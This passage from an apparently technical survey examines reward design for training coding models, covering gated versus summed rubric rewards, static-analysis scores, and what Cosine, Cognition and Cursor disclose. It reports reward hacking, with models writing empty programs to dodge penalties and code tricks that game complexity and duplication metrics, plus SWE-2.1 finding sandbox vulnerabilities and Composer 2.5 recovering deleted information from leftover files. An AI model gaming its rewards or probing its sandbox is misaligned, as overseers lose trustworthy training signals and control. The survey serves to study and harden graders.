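*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) shows a risk of such sums. As its experiments added more terms to the reward, the total rose, but mostly because of the terms that were easy to satisfy. The term based on running the code stayed low and noisy. A total with more terms tends to be higher anyway, so the rise alone proves little. But a developer who watches only the total could mistake better-looking code for code that works. The study also found that the easier terms helped early in training, when few programs worked, by giving steady feedback.

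### Gating the rubric score

A *gated reward* counts quality only if the patch passes its tests:

*R = T(1 + λq)*

A failing patch now gets 0 whatever its rubric score, and a passing patch gets at least 1. In the example with λ = 2, the average falls to 1.7, C's advantage becomes −1.7, and B's rises to +0.1. The gate also saves money, because the judge does not need to read failing patches.

The choice of λ still matters with a gate. With λ = 5, the four rewards would be 5.5, 3, 0 and 4, for an average of 3.125. B would fall slightly below the average, so training would discourage a working fix even though another rollout in its group had failed. A quality reward is meant to create some pressure of this kind, but too much can distract from getting the code right.

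Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*. They trained models to write correct, fast programs for programming-contest problems, so their quality score measured speed, not style. One of their gated rewards gives −1 to a wrong program and between 0 and 1 to a correct one, depending on its speed. Because GRPO subtracts the group average, this reward is equivalent to *T(1 + λq)* with λ = 1.

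In the simplest version of the reward, correct programs scored higher the faster they ran, and wrong programs got no credit for speed. Compared with training on tests alone, this raised the share of programs that were both correct and faster than half of human solutions from 20.6% to 21.7%. But the share that were correct at all fell from 46.9% to 43.1%, even though only correct programs could get credit for speed.

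Chambon and colleagues did much better when they rewarded programs for ranking in the fastest 30% when compared with human solutions. They also made training more stable. The share of programs that were correct and faster than half of human solutions rose to 31.3%, while correctness was about the same as with training on tests alone. A rubric score has different errors from a timer, but the results suggest that the quality measure needs to be reliable even when only programs that pass the tests can earn the quality reward.

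### When every rollout fails

When every rollout in a group passes, the model can still learn from either the sum or the gate, because the rubric score separates better patches from worse ones. The sum and the gate behave differently when every rollout fails.

Suppose the four rollouts had all failed, with the same rubric scores of 0.9, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.6. Under the gate, each gets 0, and the model learns nothing. Under the sum with λ = 0.5, their advantages are +0.09, −0.16, +0.14 and −0.06. They would have had the same advantages if all four had passed, because *T* is the same for the whole group and cancels when training subtracts the average. The sum therefore rewards tidiness as strongly when all the code fails as when it all works.

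Lowering λ weakens this effect but does not remove it, and if training also divides by the standard deviation, lowering λ makes no difference in these groups. The effect can also occur when some rollouts pass. For example, in a group of eight rollouts with λ = 0.5, one might pass with a rubric score of 0.5, one fail with a score of 0.9, and six fail with scores of 0.2. The average reward is 0.29, and the failure with the 0.9 score earns 0.45, so training reinforces it. Keeping λ below 1 guarantees that a working patch earns more than a broken one, but a broken patch can still earn more than the average if most of the others are broken and untidy. Under the gate, a failing patch is always below average if any patch in its group passes.

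The gate's drawback is that it wastes many tasks. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, all eight rollouts in a group will fail 43% of the time. Chambon and colleagues found that around 40% to 50% of groups of rollouts could give no update at the start of training. Their rewards required speed as well as correctness, so a gate based only on tests would probably waste fewer. Faulty tests like those in SWE-bench Verified add to the problem, because the gate gives no reward to correct patches that the tests reject.

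One remedy is to sample more rollouts for each task, as Chambon and colleagues did. With 16 rollouts instead of eight, the chance that all of them fail on the task with a 10% success rate drops from 43% to 19%. Another remedy is to choose tasks of suitable difficulty. For its multiple-choice training, NAVER's team removed questions that the starting model got right in all or none of ten attempts. This filtering works less well as training goes on, because the model's abilities change.

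A third remedy is to give partial credit for behaviour. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that gives a coding model credit for passing some of the tests, so that unfinished attempts still provide a training signal. But in a bug-fixing task, most of the project's tests may pass before the model changes anything, so a patch that does nothing could score better than an attempted fix that breaks something.

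If a reward gives partial credit for tests, the rubric score should not lift a failing patch above a passing one. Let *p* be the share of tests passed and *q* the rubric score. If the reward were *p*(1 + λ*q*) with λ = 0.5, a patch that passed 80% of its tests and had a perfect rubric score would earn 1.2, while a patch that passed every test with a rubric score of 0.3 would earn only 1.15. The formula *R = p + λTq*, where *T* is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, avoids this because a failing patch earns less than 1 and a passing patch earns at least 1. A group in which every patch fails can still produce an update if the patches passed different shares of their tests.

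## Rewarding qualities of code that can be computed

The quality score *q* in these formulas can come from a static analyzer, a program that examines code without running it, instead of a judge. The analyzer can count unused variables or the branches in a function, and training can use the result directly. Robeyns and Aitchison tried this in a controlled experiment on small models. The company Cosine has described, in much less detail, how it trained a commercial model on similar signals.

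### A quality score from static analysis

Robeyns and Aitchison wrote a Python library called codequal_analyzer, based on an industry list of code weaknesses. It runs existing tools such as Pylint, Radon and MyPy, along with checks they wrote themselves.

| Category | Examples of what the library looks for |
|---|---|
| Maintainability | Complex functions; unused functions, variables and imports; too many arguments; files over 1,000 lines; missing documentation; poor names |
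| Security | Code injection, unsafe data loading, weak hash functions, passwords written into the code |
| Performance | Text building, file access or network access inside loops; deeply nested data |
| Reliability | Overly broad error handling, loops with no exit, missing or inconsistent types |

Each finding has a weight that depends on its severity: 0.5 for information only, 1 for low, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. If *W* is the total weight of the findings, then

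*q = 1 ÷ (1 + W)*

The first low-severity finding halves the score, from 1 to 0.5, while the eleventh lowers it only from 0.091 to 0.083. The incentive to fix a finding is therefore strongest when it is the only one left. The score also favours short programs, because *W* is a total that isn't adjusted for length. Models trained on it did write shorter code on average, which Robeyns and Aitchison count as an advantage because shorter code takes less compute to generate.

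The full reward was a sum:

*R = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × share of tests passed + 0.5 × q*

The format term checks that the answer contains one well-formed block of code. The reward has no gate and weights quality more heavily than correctness, so λ would be about 1.67 in the earlier notation. A program that fails every test but has no findings earns 0.70, which is more than the 0.64 earned by a program that passes every test with one medium-severity finding.

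Robeyns and Aitchison used GRPO to train three small open models on 200 Python problems written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found the problems in standard benchmarks too self-contained to bring out faults such as careless handling of passwords. Each of the 200 problems came with flawed starter code to improve. One starter program adds up task priorities but also runs every category name through MD5, an outdated hash function, and writes to an unnecessary log file. For comparison, they trained each model again without the quality term.

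| Model | Quality without → with the quality term | Correctness without → with the quality term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

Quality rose for all three models on problems held out from training. OLMo's correctness fell by more than a quarter, although the paper concludes that correctness did not suffer. The reward may help explain the drop, because an empty code block would earn 0.70 if the analyzer found nothing wrong with it, and OLMo's average reward at the end of training was only 0.63. Nothing in the paper suggests that OLMo wrote empty programs, but a model that already fails most tests would lose little reward by failing the rest.

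To check for reward hacking, Robeyns and Aitchison showed expert annotators unlabelled pairs of solutions from the two versions of Qwen. The annotators chose the quality-trained version's solution in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is good evidence that the score captured something programmers care about, at least in short functions. It is little evidence of correctness, because the annotators only had to pick the higher-quality snippet.

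The published examples are mixed. In one, the control model's code imports a module it never uses and guards against an error that cannot occur, while the quality-trained model's code does neither and declares its input and output types. But another function from the quality-trained model computes an MD5 hash and never uses it, and a third declares an integer return type but returns the string "Overflow" for large results. The library checks for these faults, so they more likely reflect incomplete learning than gaming.

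### A harder comparison

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) trained two larger models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B, with a similar reward, which programs earned by passing their tests with no analyzer findings. Kadam then compared the trained models with a method that needs no training. This method samples four solutions from the original model, discards those that fail the public tests, and keeps the one with the fewest weighted findings. Kadam applied the same selection to the trained models' solutions.

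| Model and method | Issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Judge's score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31B, one attempt | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 |
| 31B, best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 |
| 31B, trained, best of four | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 |
| 26B, one attempt | 28.9 | 9.7 | 3.96 |
| 26B, best of four | 20.7 | 9.9 | 4.27 |
| 26B, trained, best of four | 14.0 | 9.4 | 4.44 |

Cognitive complexity measures how hard code is to follow, giving extra weight to nesting. Compared with selection alone, training removed about a third of the issues. The differences in complexity were within the margin of error, and the judge's score clearly improved for only one of the two models. Human ratings by Kadam and a colleague were 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

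This comparison is a hard test because the selection step already uses the analyzer. The result therefore doesn't contradict that of Robeyns and Aitchison, whose control didn't use an analyzer and whose tasks contained many flaws of the kind the library detects. But it does suggest that removing more issues brings diminishing returns. Across 440 programs, Kadam's own ratings had a correlation of −0.81 with the number of issues, so programs with fewer issues were usually rated higher. The further issues that training removed seem to have mattered much less to readers.

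### Cosine's penalties for slop

"Slop" is an informal word for low-quality AI output. In Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026), the company explains how it trained its coding model Lumen Outpost, starting from Kimi K2.6, to produce less of it. Four signals lower the reward:

- structural complexity, such as unnecessary branches or deep nesting
- duplication, where the model writes new code for a job that an existing function already does
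- dead code, such as unused variables and imports
- departure from the conventions of the surrounding code.

Cosine presents most of these signals as penalties because it does not regard technical debt, the extra work that untidy code causes later, as a neutral trade-off. Copying a function may be the easiest way to pass a test, but a penalty lowers the reward for doing so. Cosine also rewards small patches and the reuse of existing code.

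In GRPO, subtracting 0.2 for dead code has the same effect as adding 0.2 for its absence, because training subtracts the group average either way. The choice of what to count matters more. A model can gain only so much by removing defects, since a patch cannot have fewer than zero unused variables, but it could keep collecting a bonus for each reused function by adding needless calls.

A model can avoid penalties by submitting an empty patch. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only for code in which an analyzer found no defects, and the model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. To prevent this, they added a reward for passing tests and a penalty of −1 for code that did not run. Cosine also checks that each patch is correct and combines the result with the quality grade,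 but it does not disclose the formula, the weights or the detectors.

### Why duplication needs the whole codebase

Most of codequal_analyzer's checks need only the code being checked, but detecting duplication can require searching other files. Suppose the model fixes the late-fee bug by writing a short, well-named function that counts the days between two dates. The patch looks fine on its own, but it duplicates `days_between`, which already exists in another file.

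The same is true of local conventions, such as the billing program's structured log. Whether code is dead can also depend on other files. A function that looks unused in the patch may have callers elsewhere, and a patch that replaces a function may leave the old one with no callers. Cosine therefore grades patches inside reconstructed environments that include the surrounding code. Robeyns and Aitchison used single-function problems, so they could not have tested for this kind of duplication.

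### The Slop-Bench result

Lumen Outpost scored 25.4% on the Slop-Bench benchmark, against 19.8% for Kimi K2.6, a gain of 5.6 percentage points (about 28% relative). GPT-5.5 scored 25.0%, according to Cosine's *Lumen Outpost Benchmark Report* (2026), so Lumen Outpost led the next-best model by only 0.4 points.

Cosine built the model, chose its training signals and designed Slop-Bench, an internal benchmark that covers much the same qualities as those signals. Part of the score comes from a language-model judge, and Cosine reports no check by human reviewers. Cosine also trained Lumen Outpost on other behaviour, such as planning and staying within the task, and did not publish a version trained without the four penalties. The gain shows that training as a whole moved the model in the direction Cosine wanted, but not how much any one penalty contributed.

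The results showed no general loss of correctness. On Cosine's benchmark of less common programming languages, the share of tasks the model solved within three attempts rose from 48.3% to 53.9%. The share for COBOL fell from 70.8% to 68.8%, which Cosine attributes to training that suited modern languages better. However, the benchmark has 750 tasks in 13 languages, or about 58 per language, so a two-point fall is roughly one task.

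Slop-Bench is separate from the similarly named *slop code bench*, which measures how verbose and convoluted programs become as agents extend them. The documentation for *slop code bench* uses "slop" for these surface patterns "without implying a judgment of overall code quality". Cosine's report gives no score on *slop code bench*.

### Satisfying a measure without improving the code

A model can easily satisfy each of Cosine's four signals without writing better code. The following examples are illustrations, and neither Cosine nor Robeyns and Aitchison report a model using these particular tricks.

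One common complexity score is the number of decisions in a function plus one. The first version below scores 4. No function in the second version scores more than 2, but a reader has to follow three functions to understand one rule.

```python
# clear
def late_fee(invoice, today):
    if invoice.paid:
        return 0
    if today <= invoice.due:
        return 0
    if invoice.customer.contract.waives_late_fees:
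        return 0
    return FEE

# lower score, harder to read
def late_fee(invoice, today):
    return 0 if invoice.paid else _check_date(invoice, today)

def _check_date(invoice, today):
    return 0 if today <= invoice.due else _check_contract(invoice)

def _check_contract(invoice):
    return 0 if invoice.customer.contract.waives_late_fees else FEE
```

A duplicate detector that compares text will miss a copy with changed names. A better detector ignores names, but it may still miss a copy with an extra line or reordered steps.

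```python
# already in dates.py
def days_between(start, end):
    return (end - start).days

# copied into billing.py
def overdue_span(first, last):
    gap = last - first
    return gap.days
```

A variable stops counting as dead code as soon as anything uses it, even a log message that nobody needs.

```python
total = sum(fees)                  # flagged if nothing uses total
log.debug("fees", total=total)     # no longer flagged, still pointless
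```

Matching local conventions can also mean copying a bad habit. If older files in the billing program log every error and continue, this patch matches them but leaves the customer's fee uncharged.

```python
try:
    charge_fee(invoice)
except Exception:
    log.error("charge_failed", invoice_id=invoice.id)
```

Kadam's review of 628 studies includes cruder failures. In one study, practically empty output got a perfect score on a standard maintainability index. In another, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied a security and quality analyzer. Kadam also tested having a model revise its code in response to analyzer reports, without any training. On all four models, this left far fewer issues than picking the best of four attempts, but the judge gave the code lower scores.

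### Computed measures and judges

Computed measures are much faster than a judge. According to Robeyns and Aitchison, their library takes well under a second per rollout, so 128 patches would take about two minutes even one at a time. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* notes that a linter can give graded feedback without running the program, although the program must parse.

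Computed measures are also less sensitive to presentation than model judges are. In one study that Kadam reviews, every judge changed its scores after superficial edits such as new variable names or extra comments, neither of which affects a count of branches. A judge without specific criteria is also not necessarily closer to human opinion than a computed measure. In another study from the review, language models' readability scores for Java had a correlation of 0.25 with human ratings, compared with 0.31 for an older formula based on features of the code. Both correlations are low, and for Python the language models' correlation was only 0.02.

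Computed measures don't capture the meaning of code. They can detect that a function has no documentation, but a line that merely repeats the function's name will pass the check. They are especially limited in assessing design. For example, code that waives the late fee for any customer named "Acme Ltd" is worse than code that checks the contract for a waiver, but both versions have one branch, no dead code and no duplication, so they score the same on all three measures. A judge could tell them apart if given a criterion about whether the rule belongs in the contract, although judges make errors of their own.

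## What Cognition and Cursor disclose about rewarding style

Cursor and Cognition, which makes the Devin agent and the Windsurf editor, both sell coding agents and have described how they reward style when training their models. These models are far larger than those in the experiments with static analyzers, and they work on whole repositories. Both companies leave out details that an academic paper would include, but they report problems that small experiments are unlikely to reveal.

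### SWE-1.5 and its three graders

Cognition released its coding model SWE-1.5 in October 2025. In *Introducing SWE-1.5*, Teo, Jha and colleagues attribute "AI slop", meaning verbose code with too many try-catch blocks and similar bad habits, to rewards based only on tests. A try-catch block (try/except in Python) lets a program run other code when an error occurs instead of crashing.

Teo and colleagues do not explain how tests encourage these blocks, but we can use the billing program to illustrate one possible way. Suppose a test runs the program on a batch of invoices, and one has no due date.

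```python
try:
    days = days_between(invoice.due, today)
except Exception:
    days = 0
```

Without the block, the program crashes and the test fails. With it, the faulty invoice silently gets no late fee, and the test passes unless it checks that invoice. Because such blocks seldom cause a test to fail and occasionally prevent a failure, training on tests alone could gradually make them more common.

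Cognition's remedy was to grade SWE-1.5's work in three ways:

- ordinary tests of correctness
- rubrics for "code quality and approach"
- an AI agent that operates a web browser to check whether a finished feature works.

Many of the training environments used tests, rubrics and a browser agent together. For the late-fee bug, a test might call the fee function directly, a rubric might check whether the patch reuses `days_between`, and the browser agent might open an invoice on its due date to see whether a fee appears. The browser agent mainly checks behaviour, so only the rubrics are aimed at style. Cognition designed the environments with senior engineers, open-source maintainers and engineering leaders.

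Teo and colleagues do not say how training combined the three grades. This omission is important because a sum could still reward a tidy but broken patch, whereas a gate on correctness would not. They say that SWE-1.5 was trained in these environments at a relatively small scale, and that they expected much stronger effects on code quality in later models. Their public results were for SWE-Bench Pro, which tests correctness.

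### Reward hardening

Cognition also tried to make its graders hard to fool. In a process it calls *reward hardening*, human experts look for ways to get a good grade without doing the work. The table gives invented examples for the billing program.

| Grader | What an expert might submit | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Test: no fee on an invoice due today | Code that never charges a fee | Add a test with an invoice due yesterday |
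| Criterion: "the patch calls `days_between`" | Code that calls the function and ignores the result | "The decision to charge a fee depends on the result of `days_between`" |
| Browser agent: the invoice page shows no fee | A page that hides a fee the program still charges | Check the customer's balance too |

Teo and colleagues report that several rounds of hardening uncovered many gaps in the tests and significantly reduced false positives (bad solutions that the graders accept). They describe the results as early and give no figures.

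In *Arctic-SWE*, the data company Snowflake audited three public sets of training tasks for coding agents and found that nearly a third of the tasks had tests that accepted a wrong patch. In runs that differed only in their data, removing these tasks or strengthening their tests improved accuracy on tasks outside the training set. With Snowflake's full method, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified after training on an unrepaired set and 65.0% after training on curated data.

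There is no comparable evidence for rubrics, which are probably more difficult to harden than tests. An expert who fools a test can show that the program gives the wrong answer, but one who fools a style rubric has to persuade others that the code is bad, and maintainers often disagree about that.

Experts also find only the exploits they think of. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) explains that earlier versions of SWE-2, which was released in September 2026, helped make its graders harder to exploit. This is cheaper than hiring experts, which matters because Cognition had tripled the number of training environments. It should also turn up the kinds of exploit that the model tends to find. But a person or a better grader still has to recognize that a high-scoring solution is bad.

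Two later cases show how much people can miss. Cognition red-teamed the sandboxes (isolated environments) in which it trained SWE-2.1, attacking them itself to find weaknesses. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports that the model still found new vulnerabilities four times during training. Researchers could respond each time because Cognition had set up a test in which the model tried to escape, and they were alerted if it succeeded.

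The other case comes from Cursor, which created training tasks for its Composer 2.5 model by deleting features from real codebases and asking the model to rebuild them. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the model once recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs) from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing programming interface. Both shortcuts were possible because the environment still contained files that revealed the missing information. A stricter test would not have prevented them, because the rebuilt feature could work perfectly.

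### SWE-1.6 and SWE-1.7

Cognition reports a mixture of improvements and new bad habits in the models after SWE-1.5, from which Teo and colleagues had expected stronger effects on code quality. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that started from the same pre-trained model as SWE-1.5, at a time when Cognition had about a hundred times as much compute available. The preview scored 11% higher on SWE-Bench Pro and, unlike SWE-1.5, didn't write unnecessary unit tests and documentation.

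That habit is a warning for anyone writing a rubric. METR's reviewers criticized patches for having too few tests and too little documentation. A criterion such as "the patch adds tests" would correct the shortage of tests, but a model could easily learn to add them even when they weren't needed. Baronio and colleagues do not say what caused the habit in SWE-1.5 or how they removed it, and they do not mention rubrics.

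SWE-1.6 also had new faults, which Baronio and colleagues attribute to large-scale reinforcement learning. The model reasoned in loops and checked its work excessively. It searched the code with complicated terminal commands instead of the simpler tools provided, because the commands were more flexible and solved tasks faster. As a result, users had to approve a command every 10 to 20 seconds. A judge that reads only the final patch would miss these faults, because the same patch can come out of a session whether or not it was frustrating for the user.

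Baronio and colleagues call this side of a model's behaviour "model UX" (user experience). Cognition released the full version of SWE-1.6 in April 2026 and describes it on its *Research* page as "optimized for both intelligence and model UX". Model UX is hard to measure. When Windsurf users compared models on real tasks without knowing which was which, SWE-1.5 did better than Cognition had expected, but Baronio and colleagues attribute this largely to its speed.

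In July 2026, with SWE-1.7, Cognition linked its view of good engineering more directly to its training. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) write in *SWE-1.7* that the company had been refining its principles of good software engineering in its FrontierCode benchmark and was now applying them in training as well. This could mean that rubrics contributed to the reward, or that Cognition chose tasks that required those principles, particularly the long, unsupervised agent tasks that Pan and colleagues emphasize.

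The benchmark results do not show which it was. SWE-1.6 scored 9.4% on a version of FrontierCode and SWE-1.7 scored 42.3%, but SWE-1.7 started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 model, which already scored 30.1%. The change of starting model therefore accounts for nearly two-thirds of the rise.

### What counts as success for SWE-2

Cognition discloses a formula for SWE-2's reward:

*R = S − λₑC*

*S* is 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 if it does not, *C* is the cost of the rollout, and λₑ sets the size of the cost penalty at effort level *e*. Users can choose how much effort the model puts in, and Cognition trained all the effort levels in one run, each with its own penalty. Extra work raises the average reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than λₑ times its cost.

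The formula has no separate term for code quality, so a rubric could affect this reward only by helping to decide whether a rollout succeeded. For example, a patch might need to meet certain essential criteria as well as pass its tests. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) benchmark applies a rule of this kind, scoring a solution 0 if it fails a blocking criterion. But "success" could equally mean only passing the tests. The use of rubrics for SWE-1.5 a year earlier does not show which meaning applies.

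The difference would affect what the model learns. Suppose two rollouts both fix the late-fee bug. One searches the repository, finds `days_between` and reuses it. The other skips the search and writes its own version. Suppose also that the second rollout uses less compute.

| | Searches and reuses | Writes a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost penalty | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Reward if success means passing the tests | 0.90 | 0.94 |
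| Reward if success also requires reuse | 0.90 | −0.06 |

If success depends only on the tests, the rewards for working patches differ only by cost, so training favours the one that duplicates code because it is cheaper. If success also depends on a rubric, the cost penalty still discourages needless work, but a patch can no longer make up for duplication by being cheaper. The reward would still not distinguish a patch that barely met the criteria from an excellent one.

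A cost penalty can also improve style, because verbose code takes more tokens to write. Cognition says that SWE-2 has better engineering judgement than SWE-1.7, writes more complete solutions and makes fewer detours, and it believes the cost penalties helped. On FrontierCode tasks, SWE-2 at medium effort took a median of 18 steps before it started editing code in earnest, while SWE-1.7, which users had criticized for exploring too much, took 48. Cognition attributes the difference to SWE-2 being better at judging which parts of a codebase matter. That may be right, but step counts cannot show whether SWE-2 also overlooks more functions it should reuse.

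A higher FrontierCode score also wouldn't prove that a rubric was part of the reward. SWE-2.1, released in November 2026, scored 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, against 24.1% for SWE-2. Cognition attributes much of the model's gain in coding performance to training for general intelligence and long tasks. A patch earns little credit for style on the benchmark unless it works, so a more capable model can score higher without writing code in a better style.

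### Cursor's style rewards

Cursor is more explicit that it rewards style. Its March 2026 report on Composer 2 describes a reward based on whether the code is correct, succinct and consistent with software engineering principles. Cursor adds auxiliary rewards to this main one. Some are for coding style and communication, and others penalize poor tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished.

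It is less clear whether these rewards come from rubrics. Cursor wrote rubrics for a set of evaluations, including one that judges the quality of code and comments. But the main text of the report describes the training rewards only by their purpose. A reward for coding style could come from a judge with written criteria, a linter, or a trained reward model.

Cursor also added rewards during training when it noticed odd behaviour. In one case, Composer 2 began to leave long passages of its reasoning in code comments. Cursor gives no example, but in the billing program the result might look like this:

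```python
# The fee appears one day early. due is a date, so subtracting gives
# whole days. With >= the fee would apply on the due date, which is the
# bug, so use >. Could time zones matter? today is already local. Fine.
if days_between(invoice.due, today) > 0:    # weaker

# No fee on the due date itself.
if days_between(invoice.due, today) > 0:    # better
```

Comments don't affect test results, so both versions would pass. A rubric might even score the first higher if it rewarded comments that explain the programmer's reasoning.

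Cursor does not say why the reasoning moved into comments. One possibility is its length penalty, which makes Composer 2 work quickly on easy tasks. The penalty depends on *x*, a weighted total of the tokens the model uses for thinking, for tool calls and for its final message, along with tool output and the number of calls and turns:

*penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − r) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − r))*

The parameters *k* and *r* control how quickly the curve flattens. With *k* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, the first three units of effort add 2.0 to the penalty, but going from eight units to eleven adds only 0.93. Extra effort is therefore penalized more on a task that needs little work than on one that is already long.

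The model writes comments to the file through tool calls, so their tokens count as tool-call tokens. If Cursor weights these less than thinking tokens, the model could reduce its penalty by thinking in comments. Cursor does not publish the weights, so this is speculation, but a reward for efficiency could unintentionally damage style in this way.

In another case, Composer 2 stopped using any tool except the terminal. SWE-1.6 had developed a similar preference, which suggests that agents trained mainly on results generally tend to do this. Cursor could correct both this habit and the reasoning in comments because somebody noticed them. Reasoning in comments is easy to spot when reading the code, and tool use is easy to count, but a gradual decline in how the model organizes its code could go unnoticed for much longer.

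### Why Cursor does not divide by the standard deviation

Cursor leaves out the division because dividing exaggerates small differences between equally correct rollouts.

Suppose four rollouts all fix the late-fee bug. Each gets 1 point for correctness and between 0.07 and 0.09 for style, so their rewards are 1.09, 1.08, 1.08 and 1.07. The average is 1.08, and the best rollout is 0.01 above it.

*standard deviation = √((0.01² + 0² + 0² + 0.01²) ÷ 4) ≈ 0.0071*

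*advantage of the best patch = 0.01 ÷ 0.0071 ≈ 1.41*

The table compares this with a group in which style is equal but only two patches work.

| Group | Rewards | Mean subtracted | Also divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four pass | 1.09, 1.08, 1.08, 1.07 | +0.01, 0, 0, −0.01 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| Two of four pass | 1.08, 1.08, 0.08, 0.08 | +0.50, +0.50, −0.50, −0.50 | +1.00, +1.00, −1.00, −1.00 |

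Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives a patch that is 0.01 better in style a larger advantage than a patch that fixes the bug when half the group fails. Without that division, the working patch's advantage is 50 times that of the better-styled patch. Giving style a smaller weight would not help, because rewards of 1.009, 1.008, 1.008 and 1.007 still give the top patch an advantage of 1.41.

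Division would also magnify the judge's mistakes. Suppose four patches are equally good, but the judge wrongly marks one of them as failing a criterion. Division gives that patch an advantage of −1.73, however little weight the criterion has. The patch would get the same advantage if it were the only one of the four to fail its tests.

This matters more as training goes on. Cursor notes that Composer eventually solves most of its training problems, and groups where every rollout passes then become common. In those groups, only style and the other secondary rewards distinguish one rollout from another.

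Leaving out the division also has a drawback. An advantage of 0.01 barely changes the model, so style improves only if its weight is large enough, and the developer has to choose that weight carefully.

Cursor also removed the step in GRPO that divides each rollout's update by its length. That step gives each token in a long failed attempt a smaller penalty than each token in a short one, so training does less to discourage long failures.

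### Feedback at the point of the mistake

A rollout can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a single reward for all of them makes it hard to tell which part was bad. Cursor gives style violations as an example. If the model writes one `print` statement where the project uses a structured log, the patch may lose a little reward, but that loss applies equally to every token in the rollout.

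For Composer 2.5, announced in May 2026, Cursor added a method that gives feedback at the point of the mistake. It inserts a short hint, such as "this project records events with `log.info`", into the context just before the model's faulty message. With the hint, the model might choose `log.info` 90% of the time, compared with 30% without it. Training uses the model with the hint as a teacher and the model without it as a student, and moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for that message only. The ordinary reward still applies to the whole rollout.

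Cursor used this for several kinds of behaviour, including coding style, but its detailed example is about tools. When the model tries to call a tool that doesn't exist, the hint lists the available tools.

The method has an advantage over a rubric reward when every rollout in a group makes the same mistake. If all eight rollouts use `print`, the rubric lowers their rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the group average cancels the penalty. A hint can still show the model what to do instead.

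But the teacher is the same model with a reminder, so it can pass on only habits it already follows when prompted. That may be enough for many style problems. METR expected better prompts to fix many of the quality problems its maintainers found, and Cursor's method in effect trains the model to behave as though it had received such a prompt. Cursor does not explain how it chose which messages to correct, and it reports no measurement of the effect on style.

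*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 otherwise followed the Composer 2 recipe, with rewards for "brevity and elegance" as well as success. "Elegance" seems to loosely paraphrase the software engineering principles in Cursor's report.

Cursor has also trained on how real users respond to its models. After training Composer 1.5 this way, Cursor found that the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether people keep an edit could reflect preferences that nobody has written into a rubric. But the new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may partly explain why users were happier. Windsurf users similarly seem to have favoured SWE-1.5 for its speed.

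Cursor warns in the same post that models learn to game such rewards, for example by splitting code into artificially small functions to get a better complexity score, as in the earlier late-fee example.

### Missing details

Neither the SWE-1.5 announcement nor the main text of the Composer 2 report includes the rubrics for a style reward, the weight given to style, or an ablation (a comparison run without the style reward).

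Outsiders can't tell what the companies mean by good style without seeing the rubrics. "Code quality and approach" might include reusing existing functions, or it might mostly concern comments and names. They also can't tell how much the model would sacrifice on other rewards to improve its style without knowing the weights. The weight is especially important for Cursor because Cursor does not rescale the rewards within a group.

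The biggest gap in these disclosures is the lack of ablations. Composer 2, SWE-1.7 and SWE-2 all started from Moonshot's Kimi models. Cognition says that Kimi K3, the starting point for SWE-2, had already been through extensive reinforcement learning for coding agents. Some of what users see as Cognition's or Cursor's style may therefore come from Moonshot's training. Both companies also changed their tasks, tools and training methods between models, so comparing one release with the next cannot isolate the effect of a style reward.

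*SWE-RM (2025)* shows that a similar comparison is feasible for a coding agent. It found that using a model's score as a reward raised performance on SWE-bench Verified, which measures correctness, by 3 percentage points over training with test-based rewards. To measure the effect on style, a company could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with the style reward and one without, and ask maintainers to review the patches without knowing which copy wrote them.

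Cursor's methods may since have reached SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), one of the larger AI developers. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) covers the first model the two companies trained together. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and Cursor (2026) presented the newer Grok 4.6 as an early example of what the two could build together. Both sources discuss computing power, prices and capabilities, but neither indicates whether Composer's style rewards were used to train the Grok models.

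## Rubrics written by project maintainers: FrontierCode

Cognition does not publish the rubrics it trains with, but its benchmark FrontierCode shows what it asks experts to write down. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers built the benchmark's 150 tasks from 36 projects they maintain. Each task took over 40 hours to build. The benchmark measures whether a maintainer would merge the patch.

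FrontierCode's prompts are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. Each has a short task description and the project's general instructions on testing, linting and style, and the agent has to infer the rest from the code. Cognition contrasts these prompts with one from Terminal-Bench 4.0 that specifies which algorithms to leave out, which odd cases to preserve and how much faster the result must run. An agent can follow such a prompt without judging what the project's maintainers would want.

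### A check for each quality

Lu and colleagues divide mergeability into six qualities and use a different kind of check for most of them. The examples in the table are invented for the late-fee bug.

| Quality | How FrontierCode checks it | Late-fee example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Adds hidden tests to the repository and runs them | An invoice due yesterday has a fee, and one due today does not |
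| Regression safety | Runs a shell command, which must finish without an error | The project's existing tests still pass |
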